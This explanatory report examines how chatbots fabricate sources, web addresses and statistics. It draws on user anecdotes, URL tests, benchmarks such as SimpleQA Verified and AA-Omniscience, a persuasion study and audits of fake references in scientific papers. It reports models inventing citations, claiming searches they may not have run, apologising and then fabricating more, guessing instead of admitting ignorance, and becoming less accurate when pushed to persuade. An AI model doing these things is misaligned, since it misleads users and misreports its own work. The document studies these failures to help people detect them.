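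The first answer seems to be based on the username, since "SEO" stands for search engine optimization, which means getting web pages to rank highly. The second answer misattributed a claim but included a warning that the model could not verify the username. On Galaxy.ai, the model wrote a program that downloaded all 689 comments from GitHub and searched them for the name.

The test can't support AverageAksel's conclusion that the older GPT-5.4 is more honest than GPT-5.5, because each model ran once, on a different platform and with different tools. AverageAksel also points out that users can't verify which model a platform is running. The discussion was only a few weeks old, so the comment was probably missing from the training data of all three models. Without a search, the only good answer was "I don't know". The two wrong answers were therefore failures to admit not knowing rather than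 failures of memory. AverageAksel doesn't mention any challenge to them.

### What chatbots reply when a user objects

When Murphy asked ChatGPT whether the doubtful posts existed, it replied each time that they did not and that a "thorough search" of his blog had found nothing. It added that the title or date might be wrong. When he asked why it had cited them, it said it had generated plausible titles from his request and his known positions without checking them, and that it would verify every reference in future.

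A blog reader objected that the apology was just the most plausible response to a challenge. Murphy replied that ChatGPT would check references if he told it to. Both could be right, because a chatbot can look for a post if it has web search but can otherwise only generate another answer. Murphy did not record whether search was on, so readers can't tell whether the "thorough search" took place. ChatGPT's explanation of the error is reasonable, but it generated that explanation the same way it generated the false titles.

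A chatbot may apologize for inventing sources and then invent more. A writer for Mind Matters (2023) told ChatGPT that none of the articles it had listed on music and the brain existed. ChatGPT apologized and offered a revised list, which was also invented. When asked a third time, it listed more fake articles.

Warning the model in advance may not help either, although Murphy recommends it. In *Hallucinated URLs + Fake Article Titles in Web Mode*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Young (2025) reports that GPT-4o invented links with web search on, even after instructions to give only verified ones. One link was for a supposed article in the "Stanford Journal of AI Research", which does not exist. The report ends with a note that Young posted it "via ChatGPT", so its details need checking too.

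### How a false address can look right

Most websites build their addresses according to a pattern, and a model can learn the pattern just as it learns the form of a citation. In June 2024, Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, tested whether ChatGPT could link to well-known investigations by publishers that had licensing deals with OpenAI. It found invented addresses for all ten publications it tested. One was for an investigation by The Atlantic into Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that developers had used to train language models:

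| Part of the address | ChatGPT's version | Real version |
|---|---|---|
| Section | technology | technology |
| Year and month | 2023/09 | 2023/09 |
| Words describing the article | books3-dataset-ai-copyright-infringement | books3-database-generative-ai-training-copyright-infringement |
| Article number | 675324 | 675363 |

ChatGPT got the section, year and month in the address right and chose sensible words. A model can't work out the number from the subject, so that was the hardest part to guess. Repeating a question sometimes produced slightly different versions of the same false address.

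Most of these tests used GPT-4o with web browsing, but Nieman Lab got the same kind of error from models without browsing. ChatGPT's links in parentheses, a format OpenAI had introduced for browsing, were much more accurate than its other links. OpenAI said the citation features it had promised publishers were not ready yet, and declined to answer questions about the false links.

An invented link may still open a page. The Atlantic link led to a different technology story from the same month. *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references* (2022), a user report in the AI Incident Database, describes a request for works on the mathematics of lists that returned five, all invented. One link opened a paper on "Grain mixes for subgrade layers" because the site uses only the number in the address to find the page and ignores the title. Readers therefore have to check that a link opens the right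 page.

Varga (2026), in *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility*, collected such addresses on a larger scale for a commercial purpose, to measure how chatbots represent brands. Varga asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, without web search, seven questions about each of 100 Hungarian companies, and requested an address or document reference in every question. The models supplied 2,062 sources, of which 946 (45.9%) failed an automated check.

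About two-thirds of the failed sources were on sites that responded in some way, so the models had often attached a false path to a real site. Just over half of the failures returned a "not found" error. Of the links that returned this error, 52% pointed to Hungary's competition authority, data protection authority, central bank or courts. A model that has learned how a regulator numbers its decisions can produce an address for a decision that the regulator never made.

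Varga also compared these chatbots with Perplexity, which searches the web, in a pilot covering two companies. About 7% of Perplexity's 123 citations failed the check, compared with 32% to 44% for the systems without search. The difference is in the expected direction, but two companies are too few to show how large it is.

### Telling a dead link from an invented one

Varga's 45.9% is not a reliable fabrication rate because it counts every failed link as fabricated. Pages also disappear, and many sites refuse automated requests. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, use a more careful procedure:

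1. A program requests the page. If the page loads, the link is live.
2. If the site refuses access, the program does not count the link as a failure.
3. If the request fails in some other way, the program looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive that has been saving copies of web pages since the 1990s.
4. If the archive holds a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is "stale". If it holds none, the researchers classify the address as hallucinated.

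The last step is the least reliable because the archive is missing many real pages. If a forum thread with few readers disappeared before the archive saved a copy, the procedure would count it as invented. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds overall because they exclude some doubtful links, but gaps in the archive push the rates up. The procedure could also count an invented link as real, because some sites return a generic page for any address and the archive may have saved that page.

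Refused requests are ambiguous too. When the researchers opened 383 of the refused links in a real browser, 16% showed the page and almost all the others showed a paywall or other barrier. A barrier proves that the site is running, but not that the page behind it exists. In Varga's data, 155 of the 946 failures were refused or malformed requests. Without those and 15 server faults, the failure rate would be 37.6%. Some of the remaining failed links may once have worked.

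Reddit links are hard to check automatically because Reddit limits how many requests a program can make. In Rao and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1 with web search on cited Reddit 15,273 times, which was 18% of its links. The researchers opened some of these by hand, found that they worked, and counted all of them as live. That gave GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 8.5%. Counting every Reddit link as a failure would have raised it to 26.7%. The lower figure is probably much closer to the truth, since nearly all of a sample of rate-limited links, most of them to Reddit, opened in a real browser. The links in the data came from searches, so they don't show how well a model remembers threads.

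### Why a thread is harder to verify than a paper

A published paper normally stays where it is, and if one index lacks it, another may list it. A thread's only identifier is usually its URL, which stops working if the site closes or changes its URLs.

The content of a thread can also change. Its author can delete the opening post while the replies remain, and commenters can delete their replies. Forums often let people edit old comments without showing the earlier wording. A quotation that is missing today may therefore have been accurate when the model's developer collected the training data. Private Facebook groups and Discord servers are also hard to check, because outsiders can't read them and search engines usually can't index them.

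Even a public discussion can be hard to search. On Mammoth AI, GPT-5.4 found Karpathy's proposal but could not read the comments below it. Another chatbot asked to look for a thread may miss it because its search results leave out the whole site. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit was one of the most common sites in the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but was absent from Claude's. A failed search by Claude would therefore be almost no evidence that a Reddit thread doesn't exist.

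### Checking the espresso thread

The invented claim about the espresso machine was that 62% of commenters in a 2019 Reddit thread regretted buying it. A reader could check it as follows:

1. **Get the details.** Ask the chatbot for the thread's title, address and subreddit (one of Reddit's topic forums). These details may be invented as well, so they are only leads. If a new session gives different ones, that is a bad sign, as it was for the book and paper titles that Agrawal and colleagues tested.
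2. **Open the address in an ordinary browser.** Compare the title, date and subject with the claim, in case the link leads to some other thread.
3. **If the link fails, look it up in the Wayback Machine.** A copy from 2019 or 2020 would prove that the thread existed and might show comments that people have since deleted.
4. **Search for the subject rather than the exact title.** The name of the machine with words such as "regret" or "worth it" may turn up a thread from 2018 or 2021. The source would then be garbled, not fabricated.
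5. **Read the comments and count them.** The reader has to decide how to treat people who never owned the machine and people who posted twice. If no reasonable way of counting gives about 62%, the thread does not support the claim.

Finding the thread settles whether it exists, but failing to find it settles much less. How much less depends on how good the search is. Let p be the probability, before searching, that the thread exists, and s the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a failed search, the probability that it exists is:

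p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose a cited source has a 50% chance of existing before anyone searches for it. If it is a paper, a search of the main indexes might have a 98% chance of finding it if it exists, so a failed search lowers the probability that it exists to about 2%. For a thread, the chance of finding it might be only 60%, so a failed search lowers the probability to about 29%. These search success rates are illustrative, but the difference between them is realistic. Repeating the search with another tool helps less than one might expect, because a deleted thread is likely to be missing from both.

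The searcher's knowledge of the source can matter more than the tool. Murphy could rule out a post quickly because he knew what he had written and could check the whole blog. Someone looking for an anonymous Reddit comment has neither advantage and may never find out whether the thread existed. They can still decide not to repeat the 62%, since they have seen nothing to support it.

### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

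These cases can't tell us how often chatbots get sources wrong, because nobody knows how many requests lie behind them and people rarely report links that worked. Even so, some of the reports include successes. The Mind Matters writer also asked ChatGPT for links about quantum mechanics, and about two-thirds of those were not complete fabrications. Nieman Lab received correct links to some famous investigations.

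Testing a chatbot with a single answer can also mislead, because the same question can produce an invention one time and a proper refusal another. Little (2023), in *ChatGPT makes stuff up*, repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarize his book *Confronting Evil in History*, which was published after the model's training data ended. In January 2023 he received a detailed, invented description. In later weeks the replies stated that the model had no information about such a book.

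The cases are also skewed toward sources whose supposed authors can object. Murphy, Patel, Shambaugh and The Guardian could all recognize a false attribution to themselves, but an invented comment by an unnamed Reddit user has no real author to notice it, and most readers would have no reason to look for it. The scarcity of reports about invented threads is therefore weak evidence that models seldom invent them.

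Many of the reports are also old. RPI Libraries considers invented citations less of a problem now that the major chatbots can search the web, though it warns that some sites still block chatbots. Its view is little evidence about answers given without a search.

To measure how often chatbots invent threads, researchers could choose a forum with a complete public archive and ask several models, without search, for threads on randomly chosen subjects. They could then check every answer, including refusals, against the archive. The program that found SEO-Warlord's comment did much the same for a single discussion by downloading all 689 comments.

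## Benchmarks and fact-checks: statistics recalled without looking them up

An official statistic is easier to check than a forum thread because the body that compiled it usually publishes one figure for each year. Researchers can ask a chatbot for that figure and check whether its answer matches. But this tests only the number, so it can miss a false statement that contains the right number.

### Five ways to misreport a statistic

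Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,578 visitors in 2018. The table shows five invented statements that misreport this figure.

| Failure | Invented statement | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | "Edinburgh Castle had 1,211,578 visitors in 2018." | The number is about 900,000 too low. |
| Wrong source | "UNESCO counted 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018." | UNESCO did not do the counting. |
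| Outdated number | "Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,578 visitors last year" (written in 2026). | The figure is for 2018. |
| Wrong population or definition | "Edinburgh had 2,111,578 visitors in 2018." | The figure covers the castle, not the city. |
| Survey that never took place | "In a 2018 survey by the Scottish Castles Panel, 2,111,578 people reported a visit." | There was no such survey. |

The claim credited to UNESCO is misattributed, and the survey is a fabricated source. Someone who checked only whether 2,111,578 is a real figure would accept every statement except the first.

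### How closed-book benchmarks work

A closed-book benchmark is a fixed set of questions that models answer from memory. Another model usually grades their responses against reference answers. Kalai and colleagues used one such benchmark, OpenAI's SimpleQA, to test their remedy for guessing. GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on SimpleQA when it came out, according to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024).

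In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong reference answers and a lot of repetition in the SimpleQA benchmark. For example, 119 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions, one of which is about visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018.

Google's FACTS suite tests several kinds of factual accuracy. Its parametric part, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), covers answers from memory. The company Artificial Analysis runs a third benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

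| Benchmark | Questions | Source of the answers | How the designers kept it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | Web pages, often encyclopedias | They dropped questions that three leading models all answered correctly. |
| FACTS, parametric part | 2,104 | Wikipedia | They kept only questions that five open models all got wrong. |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 | Academic and industry sources on 42 topics | They wrote questions that only an expert should be able to answer. |

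The designers removed easy questions, so a score of 60% does not mean that a chatbot gets 40% of ordinary questions wrong. The FACTS questions cover things that many users want to know, but Cheng and colleagues chose the least common topics among them. They also required every answer to be in Wikipedia, which most developers are thought to include in their training data. A wrong answer is therefore probably about a fact that was in the model's training data but that the model can't reproduce.

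### How close a number has to be

One model's answer to the castle question was 2,111,532, which it credited to the Association of Leading Visitor Attractions. That is 46 visitors too few. The original SimpleQA instructions led the grader to mark it wrong, so Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numerical answer:

- Small counts, up to about 50, and inherently exact quantities must match exactly.
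- Quantities from about 51 to 10,000 may be off by about 1%.
- Larger quantities, such as national budgets, may be off by about 5%.

These ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4.

Grading is more lenient for vague answers. If the reference answer is 120,000, the grader marks "100k" as wrong but "around 100k" as not attempted, though a reader might well repeat the figure in either case.

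In AA-Omniscience, the grading model can also mark an answer as partially correct. Its instructions for grading numbers are not entirely consistent. They count 100.2 million as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but 28.1 million as only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. AA-Omniscience uses three measures:

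- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The benchmark's instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A model that answered no questions would score 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in November 2025.

SimpleQA Verified and FACTS also report an F1 score, which combines accuracy (A) with the share of attempted questions that the model got right (T):

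F1 = 2AT / (A + T)

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. The table uses results from SimpleQA Verified, and the last row shows scores calculated from them with the AA-Omniscience formula.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34.4 | 19.2 |
| Incorrect | 62.6 | 16.3 |
| Not attempted | 3.0 | 64.5 |
| F1 score | 34.9 | 28.3 |
| Index | −28.2 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o has the better F1 score, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. The index is probably the more useful measure for someone collecting statistics, who would notice a missing figure but might publish a false one.

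A model can sometimes avoid many errors without losing much accuracy by declining to answer some questions. On the FACTS questions, o3 answered 57.0% correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 got about 31% wrong and o3 about 41%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o3, and Kalai and colleagues criticize this kind of incentive to guess.

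### Accuracy and hallucination rate can rise together

When Jackson and colleagues published their results in November 2025, only three models had an index above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

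Higher accuracy has not always brought a lower hallucination rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but that the hallucination rate had risen from 63.6% to 72.6%. The newer model attempted more questions, and some of its extra guesses were right. Per 1,000 questions, the figures work out as follows:

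| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partially correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 654 | 220 | 126 | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 672 | 238 | 90 | 72.6% |

Fable 5.1 gave 18 more correct answers and 18 more incorrect ones, so its index did not change. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5's index was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate also rose by 14 points, to 50%.

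A model's hallucination rate can rise even as it makes fewer mistakes, because the rate excludes questions the model got right. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy in April 2026, with a hallucination rate of about 86%. These two figures come from slightly different settings, but they imply that it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. GPT-5.5 was wrong less often than GPT-5, even though it abstained on a smaller share of the questions it didn't get right.

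Deciding whether to trust a figure requires knowing what share of the answers a model gives are wrong. The leading models' scores in version 1.1 imply very different shares. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 58.5% correctly and 4.5% wrongly. Excluding partially correct answers, about 24% of the answers Fable gave were wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's.

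A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering most questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on the index, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Larger models tend to remember more. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in June that size and accuracy were strongly related among models with public weights. But larger models do not reliably guess less. In the 2025 results, the small model Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, far below GPT-5's.

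### How few of the questions concern statistics

These scores are often the best available evidence of how well chatbots remember facts, but they are weak evidence about statistics in particular. Haas and colleagues classified 201 questions with numerical answers. Only 12 were in the group for very large quantities, such as national budgets and the populations of large places. The middle group had 84 questions and covered smaller populations and vote counts, but also lengths and coordinates. The largest group, with 89 questions, required an exact match and included small counts, such as the number of games a basketball player appeared in.

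FACTS and AA-Omniscience also mix numbers with names, places and dates. Their numerical questions include one on the boiling point of a chemical (FACTS) and one on the heating value of coal coke (AA-Omniscience). Jackson and colleagues do not report what share of the 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions concerns statistics. A model's overall score could therefore rise even if it got no better at recalling unemployment rates or survey results.

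The benchmarks also can't detect most of the failures in the castle example. The question specifies the castle and the year, so the model has no chance to confuse the castle with the city or use the wrong year's figure. It doesn't require a source, so an invented survey would not normally lower the model's score. In AA-Omniscience, models are instructed to give only the answer. Most questions that depended on a particular document were also removed or rewritten, except in fields such as law. That makes the questions fairer, but a high score is then no evidence that a model can say where a figure came from.

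### Fact-checking claims that chatbots volunteered

In a conversation, a chatbot chooses which facts to mention. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, checked such facts on a large scale. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models tried to change people's opinions on 707 political issues. The researchers do not mention giving the models a search tool, so the claims presumably came from memory. They checked the conversations as follows:

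1. GPT-4o extracted every checkable claim, 466,769 in all.
2. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).
3. The researchers counted any claim rated above 50 as accurate.
4. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages. Their average accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's.

The average rating was 77, and 81% of the claims counted as accurate. The threshold is generous, because a statistic that the model rated only slightly more right than wrong would pass. All 198 messages in the human check came from one version of GPT-4o. The high correlation means that the people and the model ranked messages similarly, but they could still disagree on how many claims were accurate. The main results do not separate statistics from other factual claims.

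### Why more persuasive chatbots were less accurate

The most persuasive of the eight instructions that the researchers tested told the model to present many facts and pieces of evidence. It moved opinions by 10.60 percentage points on average, compared with 8.34 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction asked for high-quality facts, yet it reduced the share of accurate claims in some of the most persuasive models:

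| Model | Told to use facts and evidence | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The number of inaccurate claims rose even more sharply than the error rate, because the model also made more claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. At the accuracy rates in the table, that is roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two.

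Some training methods also made models more persuasive but less accurate. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. Using its predictions to choose replies made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive but reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower.

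The false claims themselves do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. That total mattered more, and differences in it explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

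A likely explanation is that a model runs out of facts it learned well. It may be able to give three accurate figures about hospital waiting times, but to give 25 it has to use some it barely remembers or make some up. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but Qwen 2.5 likewise did worse in Zhao and colleagues' experiment when asked for a survey with more references.

These results help explain why fact-checks of chatbots can disagree so widely. Nearly all of a model's claims may be true when it makes a few well-known points, but a third may be false when the same model is pushed to give as much evidence as possible. Newer models are not necessarily more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which came out over two years earlier.

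### Figures that used to be right

Closed-book benchmarks mostly avoid facts that change. For FACTS, Cheng and colleagues accepted only questions that have stable answers or specify a date. People who ask what a ticket costs usually want the current price and don't specify a year.

Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports a test from early July 2026 in which the author asked 15 chatbots and AI search products 50 questions in both German and English. The answers to 44 of the questions had recently changed, while the answers to the six control questions had not.

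The systems gave 242 outdated or wrong answers, all to questions whose answers had changed. The reported error rate of 16% includes the control questions. Without them, it is 242 out of 1,320, or about 18%. Error rates varied widely between systems. In 100 answers, Claude made no errors, the median system made 10, and Copilot made 52. Copilot, ERNIE and Mistral accounted for almost half of all errors.

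Only six of the 44 changed questions concerned prices or official amounts. Three of the wrong answers show how far off such figures can be:

| German figure for 2026 | System's answer | Correct amount | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price of the Deutschlandticket, a public transport pass | Mistral: €49 | €63 | 22% too low |
| Average supplemental premium for statutory health insurance | ChatGPT: 2.5% | 2.9% | 0.4 percentage points too low |
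| Basic tax allowance | Perplexity: €12,816 | €12,348 | 3.8% too high |

Mistral gave the 2024 price, although the price had gone up twice since then. Perplexity's figure matched neither the 2026 allowance nor the 2025 one (€12,096), so it was a wrong number rather than an outdated one. This makes it an exception to the author's conclusion that AI errors simply repeat information that used to be correct.

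The tax allowance also shows why the acceptable range matters. The 2025 amount is about 2% below the 2026 amount, so a grader that allowed a 5% error would accept both the old figure and Perplexity's invented one. Haas and colleagues require an exact match for inherently exact quantities. A tax allowance should count as one, but the grader has to recognize that.

None of the 195 answers to the control questions reported a change that had not happened. One question was designed to invite this error. An official commission had recommended raising Germany's broadcasting fee from €18.36 to €18.94, but the government had never put the well-publicized proposal into effect. All 15 systems gave the correct fee. This is encouraging, but the answers covered only six questions, most of them about very well-known facts. The US federal minimum wage, for example, has been $7.25 since 2009, so the same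 figure appears in many years of web pages. Chatbots may still invent changes to obscure statistics.

An answer from memory is likely to favor old figures. The figure may have changed after the model's training data ended, or the old figure may appear on far more pages in that data than the new one. The test can't show how much either reason contributed, because the author used each product's default settings and some systems searched the web. The author thinks the systems that searched for every question stayed current and those that relied on memory did not. Copilot doesn't fit that explanation, since it visibly searched and still had the most errors.

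Some chatbots attached a current date to outdated information, so such a date is not evidence that the information was checked. Mistral stated that the Deutschlandticket costs €49 "in 2026", and Qwen added "as of July 2026" to a description of a phone range that Apple had replaced the previous September. The language of the question can also affect the answer. ChatGPT gave the current tax rate for restaurant meals in Germany when asked in German, but the old rate when asked in English.

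## Audits and case registers: fabricated sources in papers, courts and official reports

Unlike benchmarks and controlled experiments, in which researchers write the prompts, audits of published documents measure the fabricated sources that remain after people have chosen a chatbot, asked for what they wanted and checked the answer as much as they usually would. Checking doesn't catch every fabricated source. Maxim Topaz, who led the experiment with 26 models, describes an example in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (a Chinese news report on fake references in biomedicine). Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal and, knowing that chatbots invent sources, had checked all the references, but the journal's editor questioned one that turned out not to exist.

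Auditors see only the finished document, so they rarely know which model the author used, whether it searched the web, or whether the author used a chatbot at all. Their counts therefore include invented sources of any origin, and an unknown share came from chatbots answering from memory.

### Estimating a total without judging each reference

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. (Its lead author, Zhenyue Zhao of Cornell University, is not the Zhao who worked with Tang and Qian on the experiment with time limits.) Three of the collections hold mainly preprints, which are papers posted before peer review: arXiv for physics, mathematics and computing, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for the social sciences, law and humanities. The fourth, PubMed Central, archives published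 biomedical papers.

The researchers looked for references whose titles match no known work:

1. A program extracted each title and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of them.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed entries that were probably not academic works, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. The researchers corrected badly extracted titles and searched again. That left 1.54%.
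4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clearly matching record, or if several papers cited a work with that title.

Even 1.54% of 111 million is about 1.7 million references. Many of these are real works that the databases lack or titles that the program garbled, so the researchers did not try to decide which ones were invented. They used the years before chatbots as a baseline instead. The unmatched share was fairly stable from 2020 until late 2022 and then rose sharply, and they attribute the increase to language models:

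estimated hallucination rate = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before 2023

For example, if 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025, the estimate would be 0.4%. (These figures are invented, and the actual calculation uses a regression.) The method assumes that ordinary errors stayed equally common. If authors began to cite more works that the databases don't cover, the estimate would be too high.

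| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated rate, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but nearly two-thirds of the invented references were in PubMed Central because it is much larger. (The monthly figure for PubMed Central appears to be scaled up from the sample.) The researchers assumed the trends continued after August and estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in the four collections for 2025.

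They consider this estimate conservative because the search allowed for misspellings and checked only titles. A real title with invented coauthors counts as a match, although Topaz and colleagues found that models often produce such references. The estimate therefore provides little information about garbled sources and none about misattributed claims.

Several patterns suggest that language models are the main cause. The rise was steepest from mid-2024. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv subfields. This link is clear, but it leaves about four-fifths of the variation between subfields unexplained.

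### Who cites invented works and who gets the credit

Authors who cited invented works tended to be less experienced. The last author on these papers had fewer earlier publications than the last author on similar papers from the same field and time: 62.1% fewer on arXiv, 73.2% fewer on SSRN and 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented citations. Newer researchers may use chatbots more, and they know the literature less well, so a false title is harder for them to recognize.

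The invented references, however, disproportionately credited prominent people. Zhao and colleagues tried to match the names in invented references on arXiv to real researchers. These names were 22.2% less likely to match anyone than the names in real references. When they did match, the researchers had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. This fits the experiments in which models combined a real, well-known name with an invented title.

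The same tilt appeared in the real references of papers that also contained invented ones. If a chatbot suggested the real references too, it may be influencing who gets cited even when every source exists. An audit that counts only nonexistent works would miss that influence.

### How many fakes get past moderators and editors

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that, by August 2025, 2.2% of their references were hallucinated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references got through. The moderators were presumably rejecting manuscripts for other faults, so this estimate doesn't show how many nonexistent references they would catch if they checked for them.

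Journals did little better. The researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. This figure may be somewhat high because some of the references counted as hallucinated could be real but obscure works, which editors have no reason to delete.

Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), a Columbia University press release, mentions a study by Topaz's team that found fabricated references in 37.2 of every 10,000 preprints on medRxiv, a medical server, and 16.4 of every 10,000 peer-reviewed articles. This comparison may overstate how well peer review works, because journals may publish more of the preprints whose authors were careful from the start. The bioRxiv figure is better evidence about reviewers and editors because it follows the same papers.

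arXiv has since introduced penalties. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, authors who submit unchecked AI output, including invented references, risk a one-year ban. The data from arXiv end in August 2025, so they can't show whether the threat works.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with nonexistent references at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025. Some conferences now check references themselves. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the organizers of ACL 2026, a conference in the same field, searched the final versions of accepted, peer-reviewed papers and found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100.

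There is less agreement about what to do with papers already in print. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* quotes two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, who want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference because authors are responsible for everything in it. David Resnik, who studies research integrity, thinks retraction should depend on whether the reference supports the results. Topaz similarly prefers a correction if only one or two incidental references are fake. When Topaz's team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers in its first audit.

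### Why the audits give such different levels

The first audit, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), is a letter in *The Lancet* about papers in PubMed Central. A second audit followed in the autumn in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and covered chemistry, physics, materials science, engineering and computing.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues, The Lancet | Topaz's team, PNAS |
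|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million in four collections | 2.47 million in biomedicine | 500,000 in science, engineering and computing |
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million with a DOI or PubMed number | 21.6 million with a DOI |
| What they counted | Unmatched titles above the earlier level | Individual references whose titles they could not find | Individual references whose titles they could not find |
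| Result | 146,932 estimated for 2025 | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers | 1,135 references in 619 papers |

Both of Topaz's audits show a steep rise in the share of papers containing a fabricated reference. In the audit published in The Lancet, the share was one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In the audit published in PNAS, it was one in 1,600 in 2023, one in 650 in 2025, and one in 435 in the first quarter of 2026.

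News reports give the increase in The Lancet as tenfold or twelvefold. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose more than twelvefold, to 56.9, because the average affected paper also contained more fabricated references.

The gap between the audits by Zhao and Topaz is much larger. Papers in Zhao's PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,390 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz found 51.3 per 10,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Zhao's estimate is about 27 times Topaz's, although both come from the same archive.

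Much of the difference probably comes from how the references' identifiers were used. Topaz and colleagues first looked up the paper that each reference's DOI or PubMed number led to. If that paper's title didn't match the cited one, they searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted the reference as fabricated if they found it in none of them. They left out about 28 million references (23%) that they could not check this way. An invented reference may well have no identifier, or one that leads nowhere, but they apparently counted one only if it had a working identifier that belonged to another paper.

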